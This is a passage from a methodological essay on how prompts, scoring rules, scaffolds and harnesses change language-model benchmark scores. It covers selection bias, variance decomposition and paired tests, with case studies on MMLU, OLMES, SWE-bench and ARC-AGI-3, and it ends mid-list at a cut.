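MIPROv2 looks for one instruction and one set of examples that do well on average. A prompt that suits most questions can still be wrong for some, so other methods write a new prompt for each query. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, explain that trying dozens of prompts on every query would be slow and expensive, so these methods usually train a separate model to predict how well a prompt will work. The main obstacle is that this model will learn to overrate a prompt that past users happened to try mostly on easy questions.

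Chen and colleagues correct for this with double machine learning, a technique from causal statistics. Their program removes the part of the results explained by features of the queries, such as their difficulty, and estimates the effect of the prompt from what remains. It then searches for a prompt with a high predicted effect on the given query. They report that it outperforms other optimisers on mathematics, data analysis and chart-making tasks, mainly because it does better on hard queries.

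In an evaluation, a method that chooses a prompt for each query has to do so before anyone checks the answer. If an evaluator instead runs 12 templates on every multiple-choice question and gives credit when any of them leads to the right answer, a model that guesses at random among four options would score 1 − (3/4)¹² ≈ 97%. This score combines the best result on each question, while the definition uses the best average score of any one strategy. Picking the best result on each question requires the answer key, so the strategy now depends on the correct answers.

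Feedback can have the same effect. In half of their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was right. They had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which a model could have answered by trying every option, since it was allowed hundreds of submissions. They also ran every task without feedback, which shows what a model can do when it has to judge for itself whether it has finished.

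### The best of twenty templates

Even a search over fixed templates, with no access to the answers, overestimates the winner if the evaluator reports the score that made it win. Imagine 20 templates under which a model has exactly the same true accuracy, 70%. The evaluator tests each one on its own 200 questions, drawn independently. The standard error of each score is

**√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032**

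or 3.2 points. For 20 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best template will therefore score around 70 + 1.87 × 3.2 ≈ 76%. There was nothing to find, since all 20 are equally good, but the evaluator appears to have gained 6 points through elicitation. On fresh questions the winner would be expected to score 70% again.

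Most evaluators use the same questions for every template, which reduces the error. If the questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, so only differences between templates on individual questions can create a false winner. If the marks under any two templates have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, and the winner scores about 73%. If every template led to the same marks on every question, there would be no excess.

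The figures in the HELM study contain some of this bias, because the "best of the five" column reports whichever prompt scored highest on the test questions. The effect is probably small, since the step-by-step prompt alone gives an average gain of 5.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the best of the five.

The optimised scores on two benchmarks may be too high if the questions used to fit the prompts overlap with the test questions. Aali and colleagues say that neither optimiser saw the test questions. But the training and validation questions for GPQA add up to 448, and the test set has 446. The largest version of GPQA contains only 546 questions, too few for two separate sets of that size. For MedBullets, a medical benchmark, the training and validation questions add up to 308, and the test set also has 308. The step-by-step prompt involved no fitting, so an overlap would not affect its results.

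The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the questions into three non-overlapping sets to keep the search separate from the final score. Evaluators experiment freely on two to five questions and read the outputs. They tune prompts and settings on a second set, typically 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% once, for the score they report. The network calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they dropped it, so that readers can judge how thoroughly they searched.

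Splitting a small benchmark makes the final score less precise. GPQA-Diamond would have only 40 to 59 questions left for that score. With 50 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points, twice what it would be with all 198. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more, so a large benchmark can use a much smaller share for tuning. For a small benchmark, an evaluator can look for similar questions elsewhere and tune on those.

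Too few tuning questions can also make an optimiser pick a bad prompt. For MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues had only 35 questions for training and 35 for validation. At an accuracy of about 65%, a score on 35 questions has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so luck can easily decide which of MIPROv2's 13 trials scores highest. With the prompt MIPROv2 chose, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test questions, compared with 64.7% with HELM's ordinary prompt and 68.5% with the plain request for step-by-step reasoning, which needed no search.

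## The view that models should be compared under one fixed protocol

Some researchers want everyone to compare models under a single published protocol that fixes the template, the solved examples, the scoring rule and the scaffold. Without one, a company might spend a month tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon tuning them for a rival's. If its own model then scored 5 points higher, readers couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the gap reflected the models or the difference in effort. Searching for the best prompt still makes sense when the question is whether one model can do something dangerous.

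Supporters of a fixed protocol also worry about overfitting. A prompt or scaffold tuned on a benchmark can end up containing its builders' knowledge of that benchmark. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an extreme case from tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an environment the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two environments are a tiny sample, but the first score evidently reflected the builders' strategy as well as the model's ability.

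### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face ran eight models through three implementations of the benchmark to find out why. Meta had adapted one of them, the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. The leaderboard used another, EleutherAI's harness, and the third was Stanford's HELM.

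The prompts were nearly the same. All three implementations put five solved examples before the question. The original and HELM prompts began with a line naming the subject, which EleutherAI's left out. The HELM and EleutherAI prompts put "Question:" before the question, and EleutherAI's also put "Choices:" before the options.

The scoring rules differed much more. Applied to the half-life question, where the answer is C (1/16), they work like this:

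- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The model gets the mark if C is the most probable of the four.
- HELM takes the most probable token in the model's entire vocabulary. If that token is some unrelated word, the answer is wrong, even if C is more probable than the other three letters.
- EleutherAI's code compares the probabilities of the full answers, such as "C. 1/16", by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens.

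| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon 40B led LLaMA 65B by 4 points under EleutherAI's code and trailed it by 8 under the original code. The original code and HELM's agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models, so the small differences between their prompts had little effect. EleutherAI's code lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of models that were otherwise close to guessing. Most of the discrepancy probably arose because it scored the full answers, although its prompt also differed slightly.

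All three numbers were called an "MMLU score". Hugging Face points out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly and tested it with EleutherAI's code would have concluded that the training had failed. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness soon rewrote its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

The episode left open which implementation was best. Hugging Face considered choosing the one with the highest average score, to show as much of the models' ability as possible. But it noted that comparing only the four letters rules out every other output, which may help weak models too much.

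### What a written standard fixes

A year later, *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) showed the same problem in published scores on a different benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 2 13B's scores ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's own documentation, both with 25 solved examples. The two models scored about the same on the leaderboard but differed by 11 points in Meta's figures.

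OLMES, which stands for Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and aims at base models, meaning models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. Gu and colleagues give a reason for each choice:

- The prompt has the form "Question: … Answer:", with a few exceptions where that would be unnatural. A space goes before each option letter, because most tokenisers treat a letter after a space as a different token from one at the start of a line. With the space, the token that labels an option is also the token the model has to produce.
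- Each benchmark has five solved examples, which people chose by hand so that the correct letters are reasonably balanced. With four A's and one B, a model might learn to answer A.
- If a benchmark has more than 1,500 questions, evaluators generally use a sample of 1,000, drawn with a published random seed so that everyone gets the same ones.

The choice that matters most is between lettered options and full answer text. With lettered options, the prompt lists all the answers, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. With full answer text, which Gu and colleagues call the cloze formulation, the prompt gives only the question. The evaluator puts each answer after "Answer:" and compares the probabilities of the answer texts. A model can do well on this even if it can't follow the multiple-choice format, but the method doesn't work for options such as "none of the above".

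The better method depends on the model. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models in the study scored close to chance with letters but above it with full text, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full text. During training, one of Ai2's own models scored at chance on MMLU with letters until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, then its score with letters rose above its full-text score.

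OLMES therefore requires evaluators to score each model both by full answer text and by answer letter, and to report the higher score. Every model is tested in the same two ways, so evaluators cannot put extra effort into one they favour. However, the rule can result in two models being compared on scores from different formats. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES gives Llama 2 7B a full-text score of 54.2% and Llama 2 13B a letter score of 67.3%, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 6 points on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which scored both models by full text. Some of the larger gap may come from the 13B model's skill with the letter format.

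Full-text scoring needs one more decision, because longer answers contain more tokens and so tend to have lower probabilities. OLMES divides the log-probability by the number of characters on five benchmarks. On three others, where the answers contain unusual phrases, it corrects for how probable each answer is without the question:

**score(a) = ln( P(a | question) / P(a | "Answer:") )**

Suppose "bathtub" has a probability of 0.02 after some question and "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.01. After the bare word "Answer:", their probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.00001. The question makes "bathtub" 50 times more probable and "whirlpool bath" 1,000 times more probable, so the rule selects "whirlpool bath", although "bathtub" is more probable after the question.

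Gu and colleagues did not always adopt the correction that gave the highest scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by length helped some models, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no", so OLMES uses no correction there.

Ai2 has since extended the standard. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds tasks in which the model writes its answer, and keeps four tasks out of development to guard against overfitting. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds an easier suite that measures how probable the correct answer's text is, which gives a useful signal even for models with 190 million parameters.

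The current successor, Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), separates the benchmark from the harness. The benchmark contains the questions and the scoring code, and the harness supplies the model, tools and scaffold. A developer can run the same questions with and without a search tool by changing one command-line option, and the software records the configuration of every run in the same format.

### Scaffolds on coding benchmarks

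For tasks that take many steps, a protocol has to fix the scaffold too. Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Differences that large can reorder many leaderboards.

Results on a newer coding benchmark are similar. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 with two scaffolds. Terminus-2 gives the model only a command line, and Codex is OpenAI's own coding product.

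| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex added 4 points for the largest model and 15 for the smallest, which fits Epoch AI's observation that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. The largest model's lead over the smallest fell from 13 points to less than 3. A buyer who planned to use Codex but saw only the Terminus-2 scores would have greatly overestimated the benefit of paying for the larger model.

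Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, and warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning to the benchmark. For finding out what the best systems can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code. A simple standard scaffold also makes a result cheap to check. A post from SWE-bench (2025) gives the command for repeating its mini-SWE-agent test of GPT-5 mini, which costs $18.

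SWE-bench Verified is now of limited use for ranking new models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of growing contamination, meaning that models had been trained on benchmark material. Contamination can raise scores under any scaffold, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between scaffolds. Epoch AI has also marked the benchmark "Flawed", and according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026. A difference between scores from before and after the upgrade may therefore reflect the scaffold rather than the model, which is the problem a standard protocol was meant to solve.

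### Developers' scores against independent ones

If developers heavily tune their own protocols, their reported scores should be higher than those an outside group gets using the same settings for every model. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA-Diamond for one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
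| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant. (Mistral had published no score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed.) But the test could detect only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more for any one model, and six of the eight developer scores are slightly higher than Epoch AI's. The results rule out gross inflation on this benchmark, but not an advantage of a point or two.

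In an earlier comparison, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not say which, because published scores often come without the prompt and temperature.

GPQA-Diamond is also unusually easy to check because so many companies report it. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one company, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A shared protocol can't help readers compare models that have no benchmark in common.

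Developers can also choose a protocol that flatters their own model. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published standardised MMLU results and complained that developers had been reporting scores from non-standard prompting techniques. Its example was a Google blog post comparing Gemini Ultra with other models.

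### One model under two harnesses

The largest recent effect comes from ARC-AGI-3. Its games proceed in turns, and a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. Human testers could solve all of the games, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model in September 2026 with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for each level of reasoning effort:

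| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down between turns. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for managing long conversations. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the earlier part with a shorter version (compaction).

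Suppose that on turn 10 the model works out that one button rotates a bar. Under the Standard harness, it still has that discovery on turn 40 only if it wrote it in its notes. Under the Provider Adapter, the reasoning that led to the discovery is still available, at least in compacted form. The harness changes how much of its earlier work the model can use, whereas a new template changes the words around a question. In the notation of the first section, the two harnesses build different histories *h*.

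The choice of harness also changes what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort. Scores vary by 45 points across effort levels under the Standard harness, but by about 3 under the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so small differences in the table may be chance, but chance does not plausibly explain the 36-point gap between the harnesses at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 a run, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

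OpenAI had raised the issue two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that these features matter a great deal.

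Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

### When the protocol suits one model better

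The main objection to fixed protocols is that the same setup can hurt some models more than others. OpenAI's complaint is an example. Its models learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and Codex preserve, so a harness that discards it tests them in a condition that users of those products rarely encounter. Templates raise the same problem, since a format that is good for one model is often bad for another. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA-Diamond, worse than guessing, because the model formatted its answers badly.

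Gu and colleagues reply that a standard shouldn't adapt to a model's peculiarities. If a model can answer multiple-choice questions only when the labels are numbers, they would rather encourage developers to build one that handles any reasonable input. That demand is fair for formatting details such as letter labels and colons, but less convincing for retained reasoning, which is closer to a part of the system than to a formatting quirk. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness differently, arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

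A benchmark can also fix several templates instead of one. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, provides five hand-written prompts per task for lettered options and another five for full-text scoring. Every model gets the same prompts, so nobody can tune them to favour one model. Five is not many, though, since by the calculation in the second section, estimating an average to within 1 point takes about 43. More templates also wouldn't have helped Astra, because the problem there was the memory.

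Another solution is to let each developer submit a prompt or a whole system. ARC Prize does something like this with its community leaderboard. Under its testing policy, a submission that ARC Prize selects for verification must be open source, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize then runs it on non-public tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts the new score only if it is within 15 points of the public score. A harness that went from 97% on familiar games to 0% on new ones would fail. But testing on non-public tasks detects only overfitting, and a company with fifty engineers can still submit a better system than one with two. Giving every model the same automatic prompt optimiser and the same budget, as in the HELM study in the previous section, deals with unequal effort more directly.

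The remaining option is to publish a standard score and an elicited score side by side, which ARC Prize now does for the two harnesses. I think this is the best of the replies, because the two scores measure different things and the gap between them is also informative. Astra's scores show that it can play nearly all of the games efficiently but does much worse when it has to decide for itself what to write down. This approach requires a second set of runs, and each score has to be reported with its label, which often didn't happen in Astra's case.

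### What another team needs to repeat a score

All of these solutions depend on disclosure. The first section listed the records that describe the model and its input, such as the exact version, the full prompt, the chat template, the generation settings and the inference framework. The previous section added a list of every setting tried during the search for a prompt. For someone else to repeat a score, the report also has to give:

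- **The questions.** This means the version of the benchmark, the split, the random seed for any sample, and any questions left out. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models, and Epoch AI runs 484.
- **The scoring rule.** A report should say whether it scored letters, full text or written answers, and give the length correction, extraction pattern, or judge model and judge prompt.
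- **The service.** This covers the provider, the API and the token limit.
- **The scaffold.** Besides its version and tools, readers need to know what it keeps from earlier steps, what it drops, and when it stops.
- **The runs.** The report should give their number and explain how it counted refusals, timeouts and failed requests.

Code and logs record most of this more reliably than a written description does. Hugging Face specified the exact code version for two of its three MMLU implementations. Stanford CRFM published every raw prompt and prediction. Epoch AI publishes its task code and, for most of the benchmarks it runs, a log of each exchange with the model. ARC Prize releases its harness code, the configuration for each model and a replay of every ARC-AGI-3 game.

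Readers can also use a published protocol to check whether the evaluator followed it. ARC Prize's policy limits each evaluation run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that, the cheapest by over $7,000. With the Provider Adapter, even ARC Prize can't inspect part of the input, because OpenAI's system passes the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read. Another team could repeat the run, but it couldn't see all the information passed from one turn to the next.

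## Separating template effects from sampling noise

Repeated runs on the same input rarely give exactly the same score. If a model scores 74% with one template and 80% with another, some of the gap may come from the template, and some would have appeared if the evaluator had run the first template twice. An evaluator has to know how much of a spread is noise before asking whether it reflects the model or the scoring rule.

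### Four sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator runs *T* templates on *N* questions, *R* times each, and gives every answer a mark of 0 or 1. The marks vary for four reasons:

- **Question.** Some questions are harder than others, whatever the template.
- **Template.** Some templates lower or raise accuracy across the board. One that cuts off long answers would do this.
- **Interaction.** A template can help on some questions and hurt on others. Roman-numeral option labels might cause trouble only on chemistry questions whose answers also contain Roman numerals, such as "iron(III)".
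- **Decoding.** At a temperature above zero, the model may answer the same input correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

Write σ² for the variance from each source, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of the overall average score is then

**Var = σ²(question)/N + σ²(template)/T + σ²(interaction)/(N·T) + σ²(decoding)/(N·T·R)**

This is a shortened form of an equation from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which also has terms for temperature and for the choice of model or judge. The denominators show what each kind of extra work achieves:

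| Source | More questions | More templates | More runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Template | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Interaction | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Decoding | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |

When an evaluation uses only one template, adding questions and runs does not reduce the error due to the choice of template. The usual confidence interval leaves out this error, so as data are added it narrows around an estimate that may be wrong. Messing demonstrated this with LLM judges that compared pairs of chatbot responses. He took the average over three judges and five judge prompts as the true value. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time, a lower rate than with 100 comparisons.

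When two templates are tested on the same questions, differences in question difficulty cancel out, so only the interaction between template and question and the randomness of decoding can create a false difference between their scores.

### Epoch AI's test on 198 questions

When Epoch AI ran a gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions and an accuracy near 77%, the binomial standard error of a single run is

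**√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030**

or 3 points. The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.06 standard deviations above the lowest. Four independent runs would therefore span about 6 points even if the settings made no difference at all.

That calculation assumes each run used its own set of questions, but all the settings shared the same 198. To find the expected range for shared questions, an evaluator needs to know how much of the 3 points comes from decoding.

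*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that a model's success rates on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is its overall accuracy. For most questions, the model is then either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The variance of the success rates under this distribution is *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which is half of the total variance, and the other half comes from decoding. On GPQA-Diamond, repeated runs of one set-up would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the scores from four runs would span about 4.4 points.

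Averaging each score over four runs reduces the expected range further, to 2.2 points, and averaging over sixteen reduces it to 1.1. Epoch AI doesn't say how many runs each of its averages covers. A range of 6 points would be unremarkable if each score came from one run, but chance would be a poor explanation for it if each score averaged sixteen.

Epoch AI concludes that the differences were not statistically significant, given how few questions the benchmark has, and adds that scores vary within this range even under a single implementation. I find the second point more informative, because runs of one implementation share both the questions and the template. It also agrees with Wang's distribution, which implies that eight runs of one set-up would span about 6 points.

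Prompts could still affect gpt-oss's scores despite this result. Two single runs have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so a real effect of 2 or 3 points would usually go undetected. Epoch AI also varied the temperature along with the prompts, and its published range covers both.

The right margin of error also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. In NIST's tests of 22 models, the ordinary standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Two models could therefore differ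 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The same distinction applies to templates. An evaluator can count the interaction between template and question as a real effect when asking only which template scores higher on these 198 questions, but has to count it as noise when recommending a template for other science questions, because those would interact with the template differently.

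### The same gap with strong and weak evidence

Imagine that a model answers 1,000 questions under two templates and scores 60% with the first and 63% with the second. The scores alone don't show how strong the evidence for a difference is. That depends on how many questions changed from right to wrong or back, and two very different patterns fit the same scores:

| | Few answers change | Many answers change |
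|---|---|---|
| Right under both templates | 550 | 315 |
| Right only under the first | 50 | 285 |
| Right only under the second | 80 | 315 |
| Wrong under both | 320 | 85 |
| McNemar's z | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| p-value | 0.009 | 0.22 |

McNemar's test ignores the questions with the same result under both templates, because they say nothing about which template is better. If *b* questions are right only under the first template and *c* only under the second, then

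**z = (c − b) / √(b + c)**

In the first pattern, z is 30/√130 ≈ 2.6. If the templates were equally good, each of the 130 changed questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 80 would occur less than 1% of the time. In the second pattern, z is 30/√600 ≈ 1.2, and a split of 285 to 315 is about as even as you would usually get from 600 coin tosses. A test that compared only the two percentages would give a z of 1.4 for both patterns, so it would miss the effect in the first.

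The second pattern is extreme. If the answers under the two templates were unrelated, the model would answer about 222 questions correctly only under the first template and about 252 only under the second. One model's answers under two templates should normally agree much more than that, so pairing is especially useful for studying prompt sensitivity.

Repeated runs make the comparison sharper still, because some of the changed answers come from decoding and would have changed under a single template too. With several runs, the evaluator computes the model's success rate on each question under each template, takes the difference, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √N to get the standard error. Wang works through the effect for the 164 problems of HumanEval, with two models near 50% accuracy:

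| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

His figures are for pairs of models, and he expects larger reductions when the two things compared are similar. Setting the temperature close to zero does not replace averaging. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the decoding noise but increased the noise from the questions, so the total stayed the same.

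A threshold of 1.96 for z is also too low if the evaluator picked the two templates because they had the best and worst scores. Twelve equally good templates form 66 pairs, and the most extreme pair will often look significant. Tukey's method, a standard correction for comparing every pair in a group, raises the threshold to about 3.3 for 12 templates. A z of 2.6 is therefore too low to separate the best and worst of 12, though it is good evidence of a difference between two templates chosen in advance.

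### More templates, larger spreads

A normal approximation gives a rough estimate of how quickly the spread in scores widens as an evaluator adds templates. The last column below shows the average spread on GPQA-Diamond if every template had a true accuracy of 77%, the evaluator ran each one once, and half of the variance came from decoding.

| Templates | Expected spread, in standard deviations | Spread from decoding noise alone |
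|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.5 points |
| 12 | 3.3 | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10.6 points |
| 320 | 5.8 | 12.3 points |

An evaluator could therefore report a spread of 12 points for a model that the templates didn't affect at all.

The spread in scores tends to grow with the number of templates, even when the noise is small. Sclar and colleagues reported median spreads of 7.5 points over 10 formats and 6.4 points over 320 (for GPT-3.5). Under the normal model, 6.4 points over 320 formats corresponds to only about 3.4 over 10, so the two results are less similar than they look. The conversion is rough because real scores occasionally collapse, which a normal distribution doesn't allow for. A spread over the 12 templates that Hua and colleagues used would need a similar adjustment. The standard deviation, which they also reported, doesn't tend to grow with the number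 of templates, so it is better for comparing studies.

Sampling noise also affects rankings, particularly on small sets of questions. In the paraphrase study by Mizrahi and colleagues, each score came from at most 100 questions. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, reports that some of the LMENTRY tasks had as few as 26, so a single answer could change a score by almost 4 percentage points.

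Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions, and one is truly 3 points better. Each model gives the same answer to 70 questions under every template, and on the other 30 each new template gives it an independent 50% chance of being right. No template systematically favours either model. The difference between their scores still has a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.25) ≈ 3.9 points, so the weaker model scores higher under about one template in five. With 1,000 questions and the same proportion of unstable answers, the standard deviation falls to 1.2 points, and the weaker model leads under fewer than one template in a hundred. Longer tests would probably remove some of the reversals in the paraphrase study in the same way, but they would not remove the 28- and 46-point effects of changing one word.

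### Why published shares disagree

Several groups have estimated how much of the variance in real evaluations comes from the prompt, and their estimates differ widely. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions by paraphrasing them and by adding typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and personas. They attribute about half of the variance in most open models' scores to these changes, and over half on MMLU and GPQA. Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to the prompt.

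The two percentages measure different things. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of individual marks into two parts:

**Var(mark) = variance between questions + average variance within a question**

Romanou and colleagues use the second part as their measure of prompt sensitivity, but they ran each altered question only once, so it combines the template, interaction and decoding terms. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly regardless of its wording, that question adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the "prompt" part. Under Wang's distribution, decoding alone would account for half of the total. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe their figure as an upper bound. The falls in average accuracy are better evidence that their changes had a real effect. The most damaging word-level change on each benchmark, such as a typo, lowered the open models' accuracy by 7 to 9 points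 on average.

Messing's 2.7% is a share of the variance of an average over 200 questions and four prompts, for three models. Averaging shrank the interaction and decoding terms to almost nothing. Accuracy under the four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, so the template term was small too. But this share would grow with a longer test. With 14,000 questions instead of 200, the question term would be 70 times smaller and the template term would not change.

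A fifth prompt in Messing's study left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. He excluded it because it didn't ask for the same form of answer as the others. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off responses wrong, the prompt's share would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. The result can therefore depend on one bad template out of five, which supports Hua and colleagues' argument that studies of prompt sensitivity often measure scoring failures.

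Sampling noise is also large in tasks without right answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models to generate ideas many times under each prompt. The choice of prompt explained 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 34%. Comparing the number of ideas in one response from each of two prompts would therefore mostly measure sampling noise. Prompts had much more influence on the quality of the ideas than on their number.

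Messing treats each agent harness as a prompt variant. He reanalysed results for 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's error bars, which cover only reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. No neighbouring pair was clearly separated once he added the variation between tasks and the variation in how well each harness suits each model (a standard deviation of 3.5 points).

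### Estimating 100 templates from a few hundred answers

To avoid running every template on every question, Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, a method that estimates the full distribution of scores from a small fraction of the combinations. They borrow a model from educational testing, item response theory, which was designed for pupils who sit different exam questions. Here the templates take the place of the pupils. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that the language model answers question *j* correctly under template *i* is

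**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))**

where θᵢ measures how good the template is and βⱼ how hard the question is. A template with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of success on an easy question with β = −1, and a 27% chance on a hard one with β = 2. For a slightly worse template with θ = 0.5, the chances are 82% and 18%.

The method has four steps:

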